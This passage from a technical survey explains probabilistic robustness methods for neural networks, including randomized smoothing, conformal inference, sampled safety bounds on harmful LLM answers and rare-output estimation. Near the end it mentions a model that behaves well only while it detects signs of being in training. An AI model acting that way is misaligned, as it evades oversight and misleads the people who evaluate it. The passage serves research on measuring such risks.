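An epsilon of 1/255 needs a radius of 1.52, so according to the table, certified accuracy in 2019 was between 19% and 37%. That compares well with the 6% that Gowal and colleagues had certified a year earlier on reduced-size ImageNet images, although their guarantee was deterministic. An epsilon of 8/255 needs a radius of 12.2, so with 100,000 copies σ must be at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white.

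Larger images can tolerate more noise, because averaging each 4 by 4 block of pixels cuts the noise to a quarter. Going from 56 by 56 pixels to 224 by 224 could therefore allow four times the σ and four times the radius. But √d also grows fourfold, so the permitted change per pixel stays the same.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other kinds of change. In 2020, Avrim Blum and colleagues proved that no kind of noise avoids the problem for changes to every pixel. The noise in nearly every pixel must grow in proportion to √d to guarantee a fixed epsilon for every possible base classifier. A method that uses more information about the classifier than its votes could still do better.

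### Conformal methods

Some tools use sampling to estimate the set of possible outputs that a verifier would otherwise compute. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, do this with conformal inference, a statistical method for predicting the range of future observations:

1. They run the network on several thousand random inputs from the allowed set.
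2. They take the smallest convex set around the resulting outputs, after compressing them to fewer dimensions.
3. They run the network on a fresh batch of random inputs and measure how far each output falls from that set.
4. They sort these errors and enlarge the set by one of the largest.

If the set is enlarged using the second-largest error from 8,000 fresh inputs, then with 99.7% confidence it contains the outputs of at least 99.9% of inputs drawn in the same way. This fails only if at most one of the 8,000 errors was among the worst 0.1%, when the expected number is eight. The chance of that is about 9 × e^−8, or 0.3%.

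The method suits segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. Conformal inference uses a single error per run that covers all the outputs. Separate 99.9% guarantees for the 691,200 pixels of a 720 by 960 road scene would give no useful guarantee for the whole image, because their chances of failure can add up to more than 1. Each analysis of a network with 12.5 million parameters took 18 minutes on average. For a network with 66 million parameters, a simpler version took 3.5 minutes, with 921 samples and 99% coverage instead of 99.9%.

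The competition tool NNV includes this method. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tried it on three of the 72 specifications for an object detector called TinyYOLO. Each took about two minutes and 9,230 samples to reach 99.9% coverage with 99.9% confidence. The tool reported that all three properties held, but Tumlin and colleagues state that the computed set may leave out the outputs of some inputs, so it could miss a counterexample.

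Ladner and colleagues report that n2v, the Python successor to NNV, also has a conformal mode. The competition's scoring rules treat probabilistic answers the same as proofs.

### One prompt, many possible answers

A language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, so a prompt that gets a harmless answer a thousand times may still get a harmful one later. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability, over the model's random choice of tokens, that one fixed prompt gets a harmful answer. The bounds do not cover any other prompt, even a reworded one.

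The seven experiments used Microsoft's Phi-4 and two Llama models with three and eight billion parameters, with answers of up to 128 tokens. In most experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained a term from a short list. For a question about the ingredients of an explosive, the list named three acids, so a refusal that mentioned one of them would also count as harmful.

The upper bounds come from ordinary sampling. Each test generated only about 1,000 tokens in total, and when no harmful answer appeared, the upper bound was between 3.8% and 28.4%. The formula gives about 3.7/n instead of 3/n because it splits the 5% risk of error between an upper and a lower bound, so these bounds correspond to samples of 11 to 95 answers.

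The new part is a lower bound on the probability of harm that holds with certainty rather than at some statistical confidence level. All possible answers form a tree that branches at every token, and an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities along its path. Once a partial answer is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful, so the method adds the partial answer's whole probability to a running total, which can never exceed the true probability of harm.

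To find harmful branches quickly, the method compares the model's internal values with a harmful direction, which is the average difference between those values for 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers. It then explores partial answers that are likely and close to this direction. If the direction is a poor guide, the bound will be lower but still correct.

The table shows some of the results. A higher temperature makes the model sample unlikely tokens more often. At each step, the model sampled from its 10 most likely tokens, except in the last row, where it sampled from 20.

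| Model | Request | Temperature | Lower bound, tree | Lower bound, sampling | Upper bound, sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4 | explosive | 1.0 | 2.3 × 10^−14 | 0 | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | explosive | 0.8 | 6.0 × 10^−7 | 0 | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | bank robbery | 0.4 | 1.3 × 10^−6 | 0 | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | bank robbery | 1.0 | 4.2 × 10^−9 | 2.4% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wi-Fi hacking | 1.0 | 5.7 × 10^−16 | 2.7% | 23.5% |

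These bounds are far apart. In the second row, the true probability could be anywhere from one in 1.7 million to one in 20. A lower bound above zero proves that the model can give a harmful answer, and the search finds examples that developers can use in further training. But certifying a model as safe requires an upper bound, and Nazeri and colleagues get one only from ordinary sampling. In the last two rows, where harmful answers were fairly common, ordinary sampling also gave a much better lower bound.

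In principle, the tree could also give an upper bound, equal to 1 minus the total probability of the harmless answers found. This bound would be useful only if the search covered nearly all the probability. With just two plausible tokens at each of 128 steps, there would be 2^128 answers, so the number of cases to check would again grow exponentially.

### Outputs too rare to sample

By the 3/n rule, showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion trials without a failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for estimation methods that need fewer runs. They estimated how often a small transformer that always picks its most likely token would output a particular token on a random prompt. The true probabilities of these tokens were between 10^−9 and 10^−5. The transformers had one, two or four layers,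 and the prompts came from eight simple distributions, such as random Python tokens ending in a colon. They found the true probabilities by running each model on 4.3 billion prompts per distribution, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

Importance sampling draws prompts from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. If a prompt that produces the output is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution, each time it is drawn counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. The estimate is right on average, but the method has to find prompts that produce the output.

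Their other approach can work without any hits. It runs the model on ordinary prompts and splits the internal values just before the output into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial cases. The method is accurate only if the two parts are independent, and a lack of correlation doesn't guarantee that.

Wu and Hilton found importance sampling more accurate, but they are more interested in methods that do not have to find an example. For example, if a network computes the cryptographic hash function SHA-256, nobody can find an input that produces a given hash, but we can easily estimate the probability of that hash as about 2^−256 by treating the output as random.

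Importance sampling's lead also depended on how they scored the methods. Because their score is undefined for an estimate of zero, they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) scored unadjusted estimates on the same benchmark and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to give estimates that were too high.

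Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with probability one in a billion can be treated as nine successive events, each with probability one in ten. The method keeps the internal values that come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, then repeats with a higher threshold. Its estimates were less biased than those of the recombination method, but its errors varied more from token to token. Recombination did better when the score heavily penalized underestimates, so the choice between the methods depends on which kind of error matters more.

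Other researchers have extended this work to full answers. As Parulekar and Liu describe, Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a fixed prompt by sampling from deliberately unsafe versions of the model and reweighting the results. Jones and colleagues (2025) use the extreme results in a small test to forecast how risk grows when a model handles far more prompts. Both methods produce estimates with no guaranteed limit on their error.

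Wu and Hilton study such small probabilities because rare inputs may not stay rare. An attacker may search for them, or a model may behave well only while it detects signs of being in training. They suggest defining a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, and estimating how often the model would act catastrophically. Most of the dangerous inputs would be extremely unlikely under it, so the estimate would have to be reliable at very small probabilities.

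### A failure on one input in a trillion

Suppose a network breaks its specification on one in a trillion of the allowed inputs. The methods would probably give these results:

| Method | Likely result | What happens to the failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete verifier | a counterexample, given enough time | found |
| Sound but incomplete verifier | "unknown" | not ruled out |
| 3,000 random trials | failure rate of at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence | missed |
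| Conformal method | property holds for 99.9% of inputs, with 99.9% confidence | missed |
| Randomized smoothing | a certificate for the smoothed classifier | outvoted, but still present in the original network |
| Rare-event estimate | anything from zero to roughly the right rate | depends on the method |

The two statistical bounds in the table are correct, even though the network has a counterexample. A sound verifier would not report this property as proved, but it may never finish, and then the statistical bounds are the only ones available.

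How much the missed failure matters depends on where the inputs come from. If a camera takes 30 images a second and they are like random draws from the allowed set, it would encounter the failure about once in 1,000 years. A million such cameras would encounter it about every nine hours. An attacker might find it in seconds.
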